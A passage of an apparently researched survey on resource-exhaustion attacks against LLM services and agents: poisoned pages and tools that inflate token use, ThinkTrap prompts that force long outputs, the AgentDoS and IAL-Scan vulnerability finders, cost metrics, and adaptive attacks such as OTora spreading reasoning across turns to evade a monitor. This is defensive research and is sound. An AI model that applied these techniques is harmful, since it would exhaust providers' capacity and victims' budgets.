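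In one test by Cunningham, customers wanted 22 places on a server with 16. For customers with guaranteed places, the gateway cut the 99th-percentile wait for a first token from more than 19 seconds to 1.2 seconds. It did this by rejecting 47% of low-priority requests during the overload. However, every input and output had only 64 tokens, so the test shows that the gateway protects against too many requests, but not whether it protects against very long ones. Cunningham also did not compare the gateway with ordinary token-rate limits.

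### Fair scheduling by tokens

A fair scheduler changes the order of requests instead of refusing them. Network equipment has long used fair queuing to divide a connection among users, but many fair queuing methods need to know the size of each packet in advance. Sheng and colleagues designed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC) for requests whose output length is not known in advance.

VTC keeps a running token total for each user, with output tokens weighted more heavily than input tokens. The server adds the input tokens when it admits a request and the output tokens after each generation step. When the batch has room, it takes the next request from the waiting user with the lowest total. If a user returns after a quiet period with a total below the lowest among the waiting users, the server raises it to at least that level, so nobody can build up priority by staying idle.

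Suppose an output token counts as two weighted tokens and the server can process 60,000 weighted tokens a minute. User A needs 6,000 and gets all of them. User B wants 162,000 and gets the remaining 54,000, enough for about three requests.

For two users who always have requests waiting, Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on the difference in service over any period:

difference ≤ 2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × tokens that fit in a batch)

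With a batch of 10,000 tokens, as in some of the VTC tests, and an output weight of two, the difference never exceeds 40,000 weighted tokens. Some difference is unavoidable because VTC does not interrupt running requests, so one user's requests can fill the batch before the totals include the length of their answers. Another version of VTC predicts a request's output length from the user's last five requests, adds it to the user's total at the start, and corrects the total later. This can reduce the typical difference but not the worst case.

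Users can still face long waits when tokens are divided fairly. Sheng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how long a request waits to start if its user has no other requests. On the server in the example, with the same batch size, this limit is 40 seconds for two users and six minutes for ten.

*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) compares delays under VTC, the later scheduler DLPM and the paper's own system, FairInference, when one user makes heavy demands on the server. The paper gives its results as multiples of FairInference's delays, which the table converts into approximate seconds for the user with modest demands.

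| System | Wait for first token | Wait for complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, without fair scheduling | 211 s | 217 s |
| DLPM | 102 s | 106 s |
| VTC | 90 s | 95 s |
| FairInference | 3.2 s | 5.3 s |

FairInference estimates when each token would be ready if every user had a fixed share of the hardware. It adds a tolerance that the operator chooses and treats the result as the token's deadline. It can also reserve part of a user's KV cache so that other users' requests cannot push it out of memory. Bali and colleagues guarantee these deadlines only for users who stay within their fair share.

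*Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts are an imperfect measure, because many short requests and a few long ones can load a server differently even if their totals match. It proposes two counters based on predictions, one for users' experience and one for their hardware use. An attacker might be able to evade such a scheduler by making long requests look short.

### ThinkTrap: ten requests a minute

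*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could disable a service while staying within its request limit. The attacker could only submit prompts and observe the length of the answers. On eight commercial and open models, 20-token prompts often produced outputs close to the 4,096-token test limit. Finding a working prompt cost about 2 to 44 cents in the examples given. Most prompts prepared for one model produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models.

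The researchers measured the effect on their own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. They sent ten prompts a minute and allowed up to 32,768 output tokens for each. Each prompt took around four minutes to process, so about 40 were soon running at once. After the 80th prompt, eight minutes into the attack, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

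Li and colleagues report in their abstract that throughput can fall to 1% of its original level, but this figure is hard to trace. Their introduction attributes it to a server with 16 Ascend processors that received five requests a minute, while their detailed experiments use other hardware and ten requests a minute. They measured only output length on commercial services, so they did not show that the attack would slow those services for other customers.

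An output cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, 256 still left the server slow, and 128 kept it stable. At ten requests a minute, these caps allow about 171, 43 and 21 tokens a second, so the server could probably sustain between 21 and 43. The small server in Cunningham's tests managed about 240. The need for such a low cap therefore reflects the old hardware and general-purpose software in this test, and a faster server could tolerate a higher cap.

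Li and colleagues tested two other defences with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend processors. The first defence cut off answers that repeated the same four-token sequences too often. It delayed the collapse by only a few dozen prompts, because the wording of the long answers varied, and it slowed the service even before the attack took effect.

The second defence was a scheduler based on VTC. Unlike VTC itself, it paused a request after a set number of tokens, such as 1,024, and returned it to the queue. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it, but legitimate requests with long answers took longer. Li and colleagues add that several attackers at once can still congest the queue.

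Extra accounts weaken fair scheduling. In the earlier example, if an attacker opens 19 accounts, each of the 20 accounts receives 3,000 weighted tokens a minute, half of what A needs. Wang and colleagues note that limits per account do little against an attacker with many accounts. They recommend limits on the person or company behind the accounts, who could be identified by shared payment details, for example.

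### Spending caps and what happens at the limit

A rate limit controls how fast a customer can spend, but a small excess that stays under the limit can continue for days. An agent that generates 100 tokens a second uses 6,000 a minute, far below the 100,000 a minute that Anthropic allows for its Fable models on the lowest standard tier. At the $50 per million output tokens quoted earlier for Fable 5, the agent would spend $18 an hour on output and reach the tier's $500 monthly cap in about 28 hours.

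A spending cap limits total spending if it blocks requests instead of only sending an alert. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI specify in their rate-limit documentation.

| Limit | Who sets it | What happens when the customer reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monthly cap, $500 to $200,000 on standard tiers | Anthropic | All API use stops until the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher limit |
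| Anthropic's organisation or workspace limit | The customer | Requests fail until the limit resets or the customer raises it |
| OpenAI's monthly usage limit, $100 to $200,000 | OpenAI | Not specified |
| OpenAI's organisation or project spend limit | The customer | Not specified whether requests stop |

Anthropic does not specify whether a call in progress still finishes after the customer reaches a cap. OpenAI customers should test their spend limit before relying on it.

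Automatic upgrades can loosen these limits during an attack. OpenAI moves organisations to higher tiers as they pay more, and those that have paid $1,000 can have a monthly limit of $200,000. If an account buys credit automatically, an attack could push it into a higher tier.

OpenAI applies its rate limits to organisations and projects, not to the individual users of a customer's product. It advises developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limits for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. SC Media reports that Forcepoint recommends setting a hard spending cap for each API key and recording the spending of each user, key and tool.

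### When the quota charges the victim

When a poisoned web page causes the excess computation, per-user limits penalise the victim. A rate limit slows the victim's other requests. A fair scheduler also moves those requests back in the queue, and FairInference stops guaranteeing their deadlines once the victim exceeds their share.

A spending cap can lock the victim out. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, API use stops for the whole organisation. One poisoned research agent could therefore disable the company's customer support, possibly for weeks.

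Separate spend limits can keep an attack on one agent from using up the whole budget. A company with a $1,000 monthly cap could put its web-reading agent in a workspace with a $100 limit, leaving at least $900 for its other agents if that one is attacked. It would have to create a new workspace, because Anthropic does not allow spend limits on the default one. A daily limit restores access sooner than a monthly one, but at $10 a day, repeated attacks could still cost $300 in a month.

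Per-customer limits protect other users when an attack makes one customer's agent use too many resources. They are weaker if an attacker poisons a popular page or tool and many customers' agents read it at about the same time. The excess usage then comes from unrelated customers with their own payment details, so the service cannot group them as it would one attacker's accounts.

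## Finding missing limits before deployment

The limits described so far protect an agent only where developers have applied them. One retry loop or download function without a limit can leave the whole agent exposed. Developers can search for such gaps before release with static analysis, which examines the code without running it, and with fuzzing, which runs the program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures.

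### Steering tests towards costly operations

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in a system called AgentDoS, which tests whether someone who can only send ordinary requests to an agent can exhaust the memory or disk space of its server. Such an attack would stop the agent from responding rather than raise the token bill.

AgentDoS first searches the source code for operations that store data, such as adding an item to a list or writing a file. It then works out whether the agent keeps the data for one turn, for one session or indefinitely. An attacker has to fill the server with a single request if the agent deletes the data after each turn, but can build the data up over many sessions if the agent never deletes it. AgentDoS discards operations that user input cannot affect and those that already have an explicit size check.

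In a simplified example from a real agent, each download stops after 30 seconds, which allows about 300 MB, and each session allows about ten requests. Both limits work, but the agent never deletes the files. A session can therefore leave about 3 GB behind, and four sessions fill a 10 GB disk. An attacker could also stop just before the disk is full, so that an honest user's download fills it and that user appears responsible.

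The second stage is directed grey-box fuzzing, meaning that each test aims at a chosen operation in the code and the fuzzer uses some information from inside the running program. Conventional fuzzers often change the input at random, which rarely produces a meaningful request in plain language. AgentDoS instead has a language model write the requests, using the agent's instructions and the names of the functions that lead to the target operation.

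AgentDoS scores each request on how close the run came to the target operation and how well the request's wording fits that operation. It also scores how much of the server's memory or disk the request used:

resource score = (use during or after the request − use before it) ÷ total available × 100

The calculation uses the peak during the request for data that lasts only one turn, and the amount left afterwards for longer-lasting data. AgentDoS then revises the highest-scoring requests, with a penalty for those it has already chosen often. It revises them first to reach the operation, then to increase that operation's resource use.

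AgentDoS reports a vulnerability if the agent stops responding while it carries out the target operation. It tests each operation for up to 20 minutes, stopping early if it makes little progress for three minutes. Measuring resource use made a large difference. AgentFuzz, an earlier fuzzer that steers requests towards chosen operations but not towards higher resource use, found only three of the 38 known vulnerabilities in the same agents.

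### 36 vulnerabilities in 16 agents

Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them. When the paper appeared, 15 of the vulnerabilities had CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

| How long the agent keeps the data | Operations selected for testing | Memory vulnerabilities | Disk vulnerabilities |
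|---|---|---|---|
| Until the end of the turn | 1,566 | 11 | 6 |
| Until the end of the session | 286 | 5 | 0 |
| Indefinitely | 173 | 0 | 14 |

Operations that keep data indefinitely made up 9% of the selected operations but 39% of the vulnerabilities. In the five best-known agents, 18 of the 29 such operations stored logs and other records for developers, and the other 11 belonged to tools such as downloaders.

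None of the 36 was a false alarm, because the agent stopped responding in each case. However, each test server had only the minimum resources its agent required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if the project gave no minimum. A larger server would take longer to fill.

Luo and colleagues estimate that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the vulnerabilities (36 of 38), but that figure is probably too high. They found the two missed cases by checking a random sample of 103 of the roughly 2,000 operations that AgentDoS had not flagged. If the sample is representative, AgentDoS missed about 39 vulnerabilities and found about half. The estimate of 39 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 136.

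The researchers judged two other operations in the sample impractical to exploit. In their example, filling the server would take more than 24 hours of continuous requests. A low-and-slow attacker, who relies on repetition or duration, might accept that wait.

Testing an agent with AgentDoS took an average of six processor hours and about $44 in model use, which many developers could afford before a major release. But Luo and colleagues share it only with vetted researchers, because attackers could use it too.

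### Finding loops without an effective limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a scanner that uses static analysis to search for infinite agentic loops. In such a loop, an agent can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent, and using tokens, with no effective limit. The loop may stop in practice, but nothing in the code guarantees that it will.

These loops can be hard to spot because the code may not contain a loop statement. Many developers build agents with frameworks, libraries that handle tool calls and pass work from one step to the next. A developer may register a tool in one file and connect two steps in another, and the framework creates the loop when the agent runs.

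IAL-Scan therefore translates the project's code and the known behaviour of eight frameworks into a common form, then uses it to build a graph of which steps can lead to which others. A group of steps that can lead back to one another is a possible loop. The scanner keeps it for further checks if the agent can reach it in normal use and repeating it either calls a model or tool or adds to stored data such as the history.

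The scanner then checks whether a limit covers the whole loop. The model's decision to stop doesn't count, because hostile input can influence it. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count either if an outer loop can restart the inner one.

In an example from the agent platform Bisheng, the code calls the model again whenever its reply requests another web search, and adds each exchange to the history. The loop ends if the model stops requesting searches, but the code does not limit the number of calls or the total time. AgentDoS found no vulnerabilities in four agents, including Bisheng. The two teams may have examined different versions, but an agent can pass a test of memory and disk use and still have no limit on model calls.

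### 68 loops in 47 projects

Hou and colleagues used static analysis to scan 6,549 public repositories of Python agents and found 340 possible loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then examined the relevant code and ruled out the loops that appeared harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects.

The other six reports (8% of the total) were false alarms. In each case a limit existed, but the scanner could not recognise it. Some limits were counters outside the loop body, and one was a framework's default setting.

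The low false-alarm rate depends on the language model. Without it, 272 of the 340 possible loops, or 80%, would be false alarms. The model was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs on the same 340. A developer checking a single project could skip the model, because the affected projects averaged only 1.3 possible loops each.

Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with a limit of three minutes per project. It found 50 of the 68 loops but used 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan, and it failed or ran out of time on 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 loops were the ones it had found. Codex and a simpler method, in which a model read the files one by one, led the researchers to seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed.

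The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share could be much higher. The search for missed loops covered only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found something, not the other 6,285. It also covered only Python code and loops visible in the program's structure.

The researchers confirmed the loops by reading the code, not by running the agents, so the loops are weaker evidence of harm than the AgentDoS vulnerabilities. In practice, a loop might end when the history fills the model's context window or the account reaches its spending cap.

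### Safeguards in public MCP repositories

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers, which provide tools to agents, and transports, which carry the messages. They looked for code that suggested a limit on prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls or spending, the four limits they had tested on agents. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) contained any such code, and none covered all four limits. They checked a sample of the classifications by hand.

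Agents using these servers may still have limits, so the 98% figure does not measure how many agents lack them. The host controls the model calls, and its limits may be in its own code, its configuration or the provider account settings, none of which appears in the server's repository.

An attacker who controls the server could also remove a limit from its code, so the scan mainly shows that a host should not rely on the tools it connects to to enforce limits.

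### What these tests can establish

These methods can find a missing limit, but they can't show that an existing limit is set low enough. AgentDoS skips an operation if it finds a size check, so it could leave a vulnerable operation untested because of a check that allows 50 GB on a server with a 10 GB disk. IAL-Scan counts a loop as covered whether the limit is three turns or 1,000, but a limit of 1,000 turns did little to contain the loops that Lee and colleagues induced in a coding assistant.

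AutoGPT, one of the agents that Luo and colleagues tested, had a time limit for each download but no limit on the number of downloads or the total disk space they used, according to CERT CVE's *CVE-2025-32422*. After Luo and colleagues reported a download vulnerability, AutoGPT's developers limited each file to 100 MB and each run's directory to 1 GB. AutoGPT now also deletes the directory when the task ends.

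Luo and colleagues call these changes effective but report no test of the corrected version. Ten simultaneous runs could still fill a 10 GB disk. A lower limit would reduce that risk but might stop a legitimate literature review that has to download many papers. The right limit depends on how much legitimate tasks need, which can't be determined from the code alone.

A reviewer can at least check that a limit takes effect by setting it very low and confirming that the run stops, even after a retry or a handover to another agent. The reviewer should also check who can raise the limit. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users tighten an operator's limits but not loosen them.

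### A checklist for code review

Each limit in the table would address a failure or gap from the three studies. The loop counts come from Hou and colleagues, and some loops appear in more than one row.

| Limit to look for | What the studies found without it |
|---|---|
| Number of retries, including after an unreadable reply | The planner in the project LiteRAG could request new plans from the model indefinitely. Retry loops made up 17 of the 68. |
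| Tool calls across the whole loop | Bisheng could call the model for as long as it requested web searches. There were 16 loops of this type. |
| Turns in a conversation between agents | In 14 loops, agents could keep replying to one another. |
| Passes through the outermost loop of a workflow | Nine workflow loops had no effective limit. |
| Size of the history and other stored state | An NVIDIA virtual assistant added a corrective message after each empty reply and tried again. Stored data could grow in 19 loops. |
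| Number and total size of downloads in one request | One agent could load the same large file repeatedly until its server ran out of memory. |
| Data held in memory during a session | Another agent kept every database result until the session ended. |
| Total disk space, with a rule for deleting old files and logs | Data that agents never deleted caused 14 of the 36 AgentDoS vulnerabilities. |
| Prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls and spending, all enforced by the host | Of the 3,830 MCP repositories, 3,759 showed no safeguard of these kinds. |

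## What to measure

Developers can review an agent's code to check that it has limits, but they have to run the agent to learn how much those limits reduce resource use and how much useful work they prevent. The results are hard to compare with published ones because researchers measure resource use in different ways.

### Why published factors cannot be ranked

The table gives the highest factor quoted above from each of six papers.

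| Paper | Factor | What it counts | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | 14,293 | Input tokens in a session | Input of the session's first call |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output tokens | Output with an honest tool |
| *From Shield to Target* | 148 | Duration of one guardrail call | Normal duration of such a call |
| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | 142 | Input and output tokens | The same problems with normal tools |
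| *OVERTHINK* | 46 | Reasoning tokens | The same questions without a decoy |
| *OTora* | 10.8 | Visible reasoning tokens | The same agent without the attack |

This order does not show which attack does the most damage. An attack measured against a small reference amount can have a larger factor than one that uses more tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the model with the smallest factor produced more output under attack than the model with the largest factor.

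Some amplification factors also cover only the runs in which the attack worked. If an attack works in 30% of runs and multiplies reasoning by five in those, the average over all runs is only 2.2 times the baseline.

### Five measures of cost

The measures in common use are:

reasoning-token inflation = reasoning tokens under attack ÷ reasoning tokens without the attack

output-token ratio = output tokens under attack ÷ output tokens without the attack

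first-call ratio = input tokens in all calls ÷ input tokens in the first call

delay ratio = time under attack ÷ time without the attack

priced cost = uncached input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Reasoning-token inflation is a good measure for attacks that plant problems for the model to solve. Li and colleagues' figures leave out hidden reasoning, which a provider would bill. A reader also needs to know whether a figure applies to each turn or to the whole run. If an attack doubles both the reasoning per turn and the number of turns, reasoning doubles per turn but quadruples over the run.

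The output-token ratio also covers tool requests and the final answer. Neither measure detects padding in tool returns, which raises the input.

The first-call ratio is practical because researchers can calculate it from an attacked session without a matching benign run. Zhang and colleagues call it the cost amplification factor, although it ignores prices and output.

Users notice delay directly, but it depends on the hardware and on other traffic. It also may not rise in proportion to token use. The tool loops that increased GLM-4.6's token use 101-fold increased its running time only 10-fold.

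Measuring cost in money puts input and output tokens in one unit, so different kinds of attack can be compared. Prices change and differ between providers, so a report should also give the token counts.

### One attack, six scores

In the earlier run of 20 calls, the first call has 2,000 input tokens. The model reads 230,000 tokens in total if each tool return is 1,000 tokens, and 990,000 if an attacker pads each return to 5,000. As before, these totals exclude the model's own text. We assume the agent writes 4,000 tokens in each run, half of them reasoning. Input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output $15.

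| Measure | Attacked run | Reference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-token inflation | 2,000 | 2,000 in the benign run | 1 |
| Output-token ratio | 4,000 | 4,000 in the benign run | 1 |
| First-call ratio | 990,000 | 2,000 in the first call | 495 |
| Total input | 990,000 | 230,000 in the benign run | 4.3 |
| Priced cost without caching | $3.03 | $0.75 for the benign run | 4.0 |
| Priced cost with all repeated input cached | $0.62 | $0.19 for the benign run | 3.3 |

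The same attack scores anywhere from 1 to 495, depending on the measure. The benign run scores 115 by the first-call ratio, so most of the attack's high score comes from the length of the run.

A shorter prompt makes the first-call ratio even larger. If the first call had 200 tokens, the attacked run would use 954,000 input tokens, slightly fewer than before, but its first-call ratio would rise to 4,770. The benign run's ratio would be 970, and the attacked run would use 4.9 times as much input.

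### What the factor of 14,293 means

The maximum in *Persistent Billable State*, 14,293, is a first-call ratio from one session with Mistral Large. It doesn't measure how much the attack multiplied the normal bill, or how large the session was. The model would have read 1.4 million tokens in total if the first call had 100 tokens, and 28.6 million if it had 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues also report first-call ratios for benign sessions. The table compares the medians with those for their simplest attack, in which a tool returns padding and a request for another call. The last column gives the ratio of the two medians.

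| Model | Benign sessions | Attacked sessions | Attacked ÷ benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 162 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 183 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55.1 | 3,600 | 65 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0 | 834 | 834 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 107 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 0.9 |

The models' ranking depends on the reference. GPT-4o has the highest median under attack, but Qwen has the largest increase over benign sessions, because its typical benign session ended after one call. On Llama, the typical attacked session scored below the typical benign one, because every run under this attack ended within two turns.

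These comparisons are rough. Most cells cover only five to eleven sessions, and the last column equals the increase in total input only if the first calls in attacked and benign sessions were equally large. Under that assumption, the maximum of 14,293 is about 600 times the benign median for Mistral Large, but this compares the most extreme attack with a typical benign session.

In the four-call test described earlier, attacked sessions cost 16 to 37 times as much as the input of their first call, but about as much as benign sessions. The benign sessions must therefore also have cost many times as much as their first call's input, about 16 times on Mistral and 30 times on Groq.

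Comparing sessions of equal length can also understate an attack, because part of the damage comes from making the agent run longer. The most useful baseline is the same agent doing the same task without the attack, with each run continuing until it ends or reaches the same limit.

### What a defence report needs

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audited six public benchmarks for attacks on language models and found that none covered service disruption, the category that includes resource exhaustion. All six score only the content of a model's output, so they would not detect a resource-exhaustion attack that leaves the answer correct. The audit left out private test suites, which may cover more.

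Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks propose that a benchmark for these attacks record the tokens, delay and API cost of each request, and whether the answer is correct. It should also state the attacker's budget, such as the number of queries per minute, and the defender's capacity. Without these two figures, nobody can tell whether a server failed because the attack was efficient or because the server was small.

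Their proposal describes how to measure attacks. A test of a defence also has to measure the harm that the defence does.

| Quantity | What to report |
|---|---|
| Cost under attack | Tokens and price per run, with and without the defence |
| Leakage | Spending up to and including the call that triggers the stop |
| Task success | Share of tasks completed correctly, with and without an attack |
| False stops | Separate rates for ordinary tasks and benign hard tasks |
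| The defence's own use | Extra tokens and delay, on benign runs as well as attacked ones |
| The attacker's outlay | Cost of preparing the attack and of each attempt |

A single attack success rate cannot replace separate figures for task success, because it can also fall when the defence ends the task, as it can in *OTora*.

Measuring the resources an attacker uses to prepare an attack shows how often it has to succeed before the victim loses more than the attacker used. Preparing one of OTora's attacks took almost 20 million tokens. If such an attack added 760,000 tokens to each run, as in the worked example, it would have to succeed 27 times before the victim had used more extra tokens than the attacker. An attacker who can reuse the text on a popular web page could reach that number quickly, but one who has to prepare it again for every task would always use more tokens than the attack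 added.

### Why cost alone misleads

Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks, ten of them under attack, and would complete them all without a defence. Benign runs use 230,000 input tokens and attacked runs use 990,000. One defence stops every run after five calls, by which time five of the 90 benign runs have a correct answer. Another stops the attacked runs after five calls, but wrongly stops two benign runs after ten.

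| Result | No defence | Stops every run | Stops selected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 30.6 million | 2.4 million | 21.0 million |
| Saving | None | 92% | 31% |
| Tasks completed | 100 | 5 | 88 |
| Tokens per completed task | 306,000 | 480,000 | 238,000 |

The defence that stops every run uses more tokens per completed task than having no defence. Yet it looks three times as good as the selective defence on total cost, and it would also have low leakage and an attack success rate of zero.

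*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, uses the measure in the last row, which also counts tokens billed for failed runs.

A defence can also lower the average number of tokens per completed task by abandoning difficult work. Suppose half of an agent's tasks use 20,000 tokens each and half use 400,000. If the agent completes them all, the average is 210,000. If the defence rejects the larger tasks before they start, the average falls to 20,000, but half the tasks are not done. A report therefore has to give the success rate alongside the average.

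### Finding benign hard tasks

To test for false stops, developers need legitimate tasks that use many tokens, and human judgements of difficulty don't reliably identify them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between token use on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need. Of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

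The more reliable way to find expensive legitimate tasks is to run a large set without the defence and select those that used the most tokens. Developers should include failed runs in the cost figures, but count a stopped run as lost work only if the agent would otherwise have succeeded, which more spending does not guarantee. In repeated attempts at the same problem, accuracy tended to peak at intermediate cost, and the most expensive attempts often reopened and edited the same files.

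These tasks also have to suit the model, because a task that uses few tokens on one model may exceed a limit on another. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

### How much honest runs vary

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the problem that used the most tokens averaged about seven million more per run than the problem that used the fewest. Problems that used more tokens also varied more from run to run. The study covers only coding, but *TokenCast* (2026) found wide differences between repeated GPT-5.4 runs of the same task on four benchmarks.

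Because of this variation, a single attacked run and a single benign run can differ substantially even if the attack does nothing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) separated differences between tasks from differences between runs of the same task. For one model, the variance between runs was 44% of the variance between tasks. The share of variation that reflects the task, when researchers average k runs of each, is:

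reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.44 ÷ k)

One run per task gives a reliability of about 0.69, and four runs give 0.90.

Ten runs of each of 20 tasks show less about a new task than one run of each of 200, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* accounts for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the data. The bootstrap draws whole tasks with all their runs, so the interval reflects how few tasks there were.

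### Averages and extreme runs

The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how widely costs are spread. In *Persistent Billable State*, an attack that varied the format and length of its padding had a coefficient of 3.08 over 11 runs on Llama 3.3 70B.

The median first-call ratio in these runs was 1.0, so at least six of them ended after a single call, without the attack adding any. The highest ratio was 2,436.5. Because the ratio cannot be below 1, the mean was at least 222, which is far from both the typical run and the worst one.

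A report should give the mean cost per run, even though costs vary widely between runs, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total bill. It should also give the median, which describes a typical run, and high percentiles such as the 95th and 99th, which describe the expensive runs.

The mean itself becomes uncertain when a few runs dominate it. Its relative standard error is:

relative standard error = coefficient of variation ÷ √(number of runs)

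For the 11 Llama runs, the relative standard error of the mean is 93%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 950 runs if the true coefficient of variation were 3.08, but only 25 if it were 0.5. The 3.08 figure is itself a poor estimate, because the coefficient calculated from 11 runs cannot exceed about 3.3, however extreme the largest run is.

Researchers should not remove extreme runs to make the average more stable. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) ran the same coding agent ten times on each version of each task and dropped the 9.7% of runs that differed from their group's median by more than 50%. This may help to detect a small difference in typical token use, which was the paper's aim. In the Llama runs, the same rule would discard every run in which the agent made a second call, which would remove the entire effect of the attack. In a test of false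 stops, it would discard the legitimate runs with high token use that a defence is most likely to interrupt.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a defence wrongly stops a share p of benign runs, the chance of seeing no false stops in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three:

upper limit on the false-stop rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The growth rule in *Persistent Billable State* caused no false stops in one set of 210 benign runs. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the true rate is below about 1.4%, so a service with 10,000 legitimate runs a day could still interrupt up to 140 of them. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, developers need about 3,000 benign runs without a false stop. Even a 0.1% rate would interrupt ten of the service's runs a day.

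The full set of 1,050 runs had two false stops. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-stop rate would be 0.02% to 0.7%. But the runs repeated the same 210 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 1,050 different tasks would.

The same problem affects the test of longer workflows, in which a revised call limit interrupted none of 60 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper confidence bound on the interruption rate would be about 5%. But they came from only 20 designs, each run three times. If all three runs of a design always had the same outcome, the bound would be about 14%.

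Testing only short tasks, however many, can't establish an upper limit on the false-stop rate for long ones. Suppose a defence wrongly stops 0.2% of short runs and every long run, and one run in 20 is long. A test with only short tasks would measure a false-stop rate of 0.2%, but the rate in actual use would be 5.2%. Each kind of task needs a large enough sample of its own, which is hardest to get for benign hard tasks because each run uses so many tokens.

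## Testing against adaptive attackers

Most of the tests described so far measure how a defence performs against attacks designed without it in mind. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, or probes it to find out, and tailors the attack to it.

Security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a system works, because designs rarely stay secret for long. This assumption is realistic for agents. Many hosts are open-source and developers often keep the default limits, so an attacker can install the same agent and experiment in private. An attacker who controls a tool can also infer from each repeat call by the victim's agent that the tool's last return did not trigger a stop.

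### Defences that failed after publication

Defences in neighbouring fields have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers. In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Many proposed defences did well against the attacks that existed at the time, but other researchers then designed a new attack for each defence and broke most of the defences they examined.

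In October 2025, Nasr and others reported the same pattern for language models. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

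*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from more than one attempt. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker sees each reply and can change its approach, while the defender starts afresh every round. When only the first round counted, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. With 15 rounds, the rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%.

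Repetition alone could explain much of this rise. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the attacker learned from the replies. The distinction matters little to a defender, since a real attacker can also try again.

Defences that enforce a fixed policy in software outside the model may be harder to get around, because persuasive text cannot change the policy. In a 2026 test of one such defence, a hand-written adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary ones. This is weak evidence, because the test used one attack template, one small model and no automatic search.

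### Why excess cost is harder to score

A test should report how much extra resource use an attack causes, and give a success rate only alongside the threshold that defines success. A prompt injection has a clear success condition, such as whether the agent forwarded a private email, but a resource-exhaustion attack has no such natural threshold. Suppose a defence reduces an attack's amplification factor from ten to four. The defence appears useless if success means at least doubling resource use, but completely effective if success means at least a fivefold increase.

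The attacker may also want either hidden excess, in which the task succeeds but the bill rises, or a forced stop, in which the attacker triggers the defence so that the user loses the task. These goals can call for opposite attacks. OTora spreads its extra reasoning over several turns, which helps it evade a monitor that reacts to one unusually long turn. An attacker who wanted a forced stop would put all the reasoning into one turn to trigger that monitor.

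The results for OTora's monitor suggest how different the two tests would be. At its strictest setting, the monitor stopped about 56% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked and 45% of benign runs. OTora's attacks were therefore only slightly more likely than benign runs to trigger a stop. Li and colleagues did not test a version of the attack designed to trigger stops.

### What a search costs the attacker

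Adapting an attack takes trial runs, which cost money. Li and colleagues compared four automatic search methods for the first part of their attack, which gets the shopping agent to open the attacker's page. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the attacker had only ordinary API access.

| Search method | API calls | Tokens | Cost | Agent opened the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNES | 7,830 | 13.3 million | $17.76 | 35% |
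| AutoDAN | 7,008 | 11.9 million | $15.89 | 41% |
| PAL | 5,860 | 10.0 million | $13.35 | 50% |
| OTora | 4,310 | 7.3 million | $9.75 | 57% |

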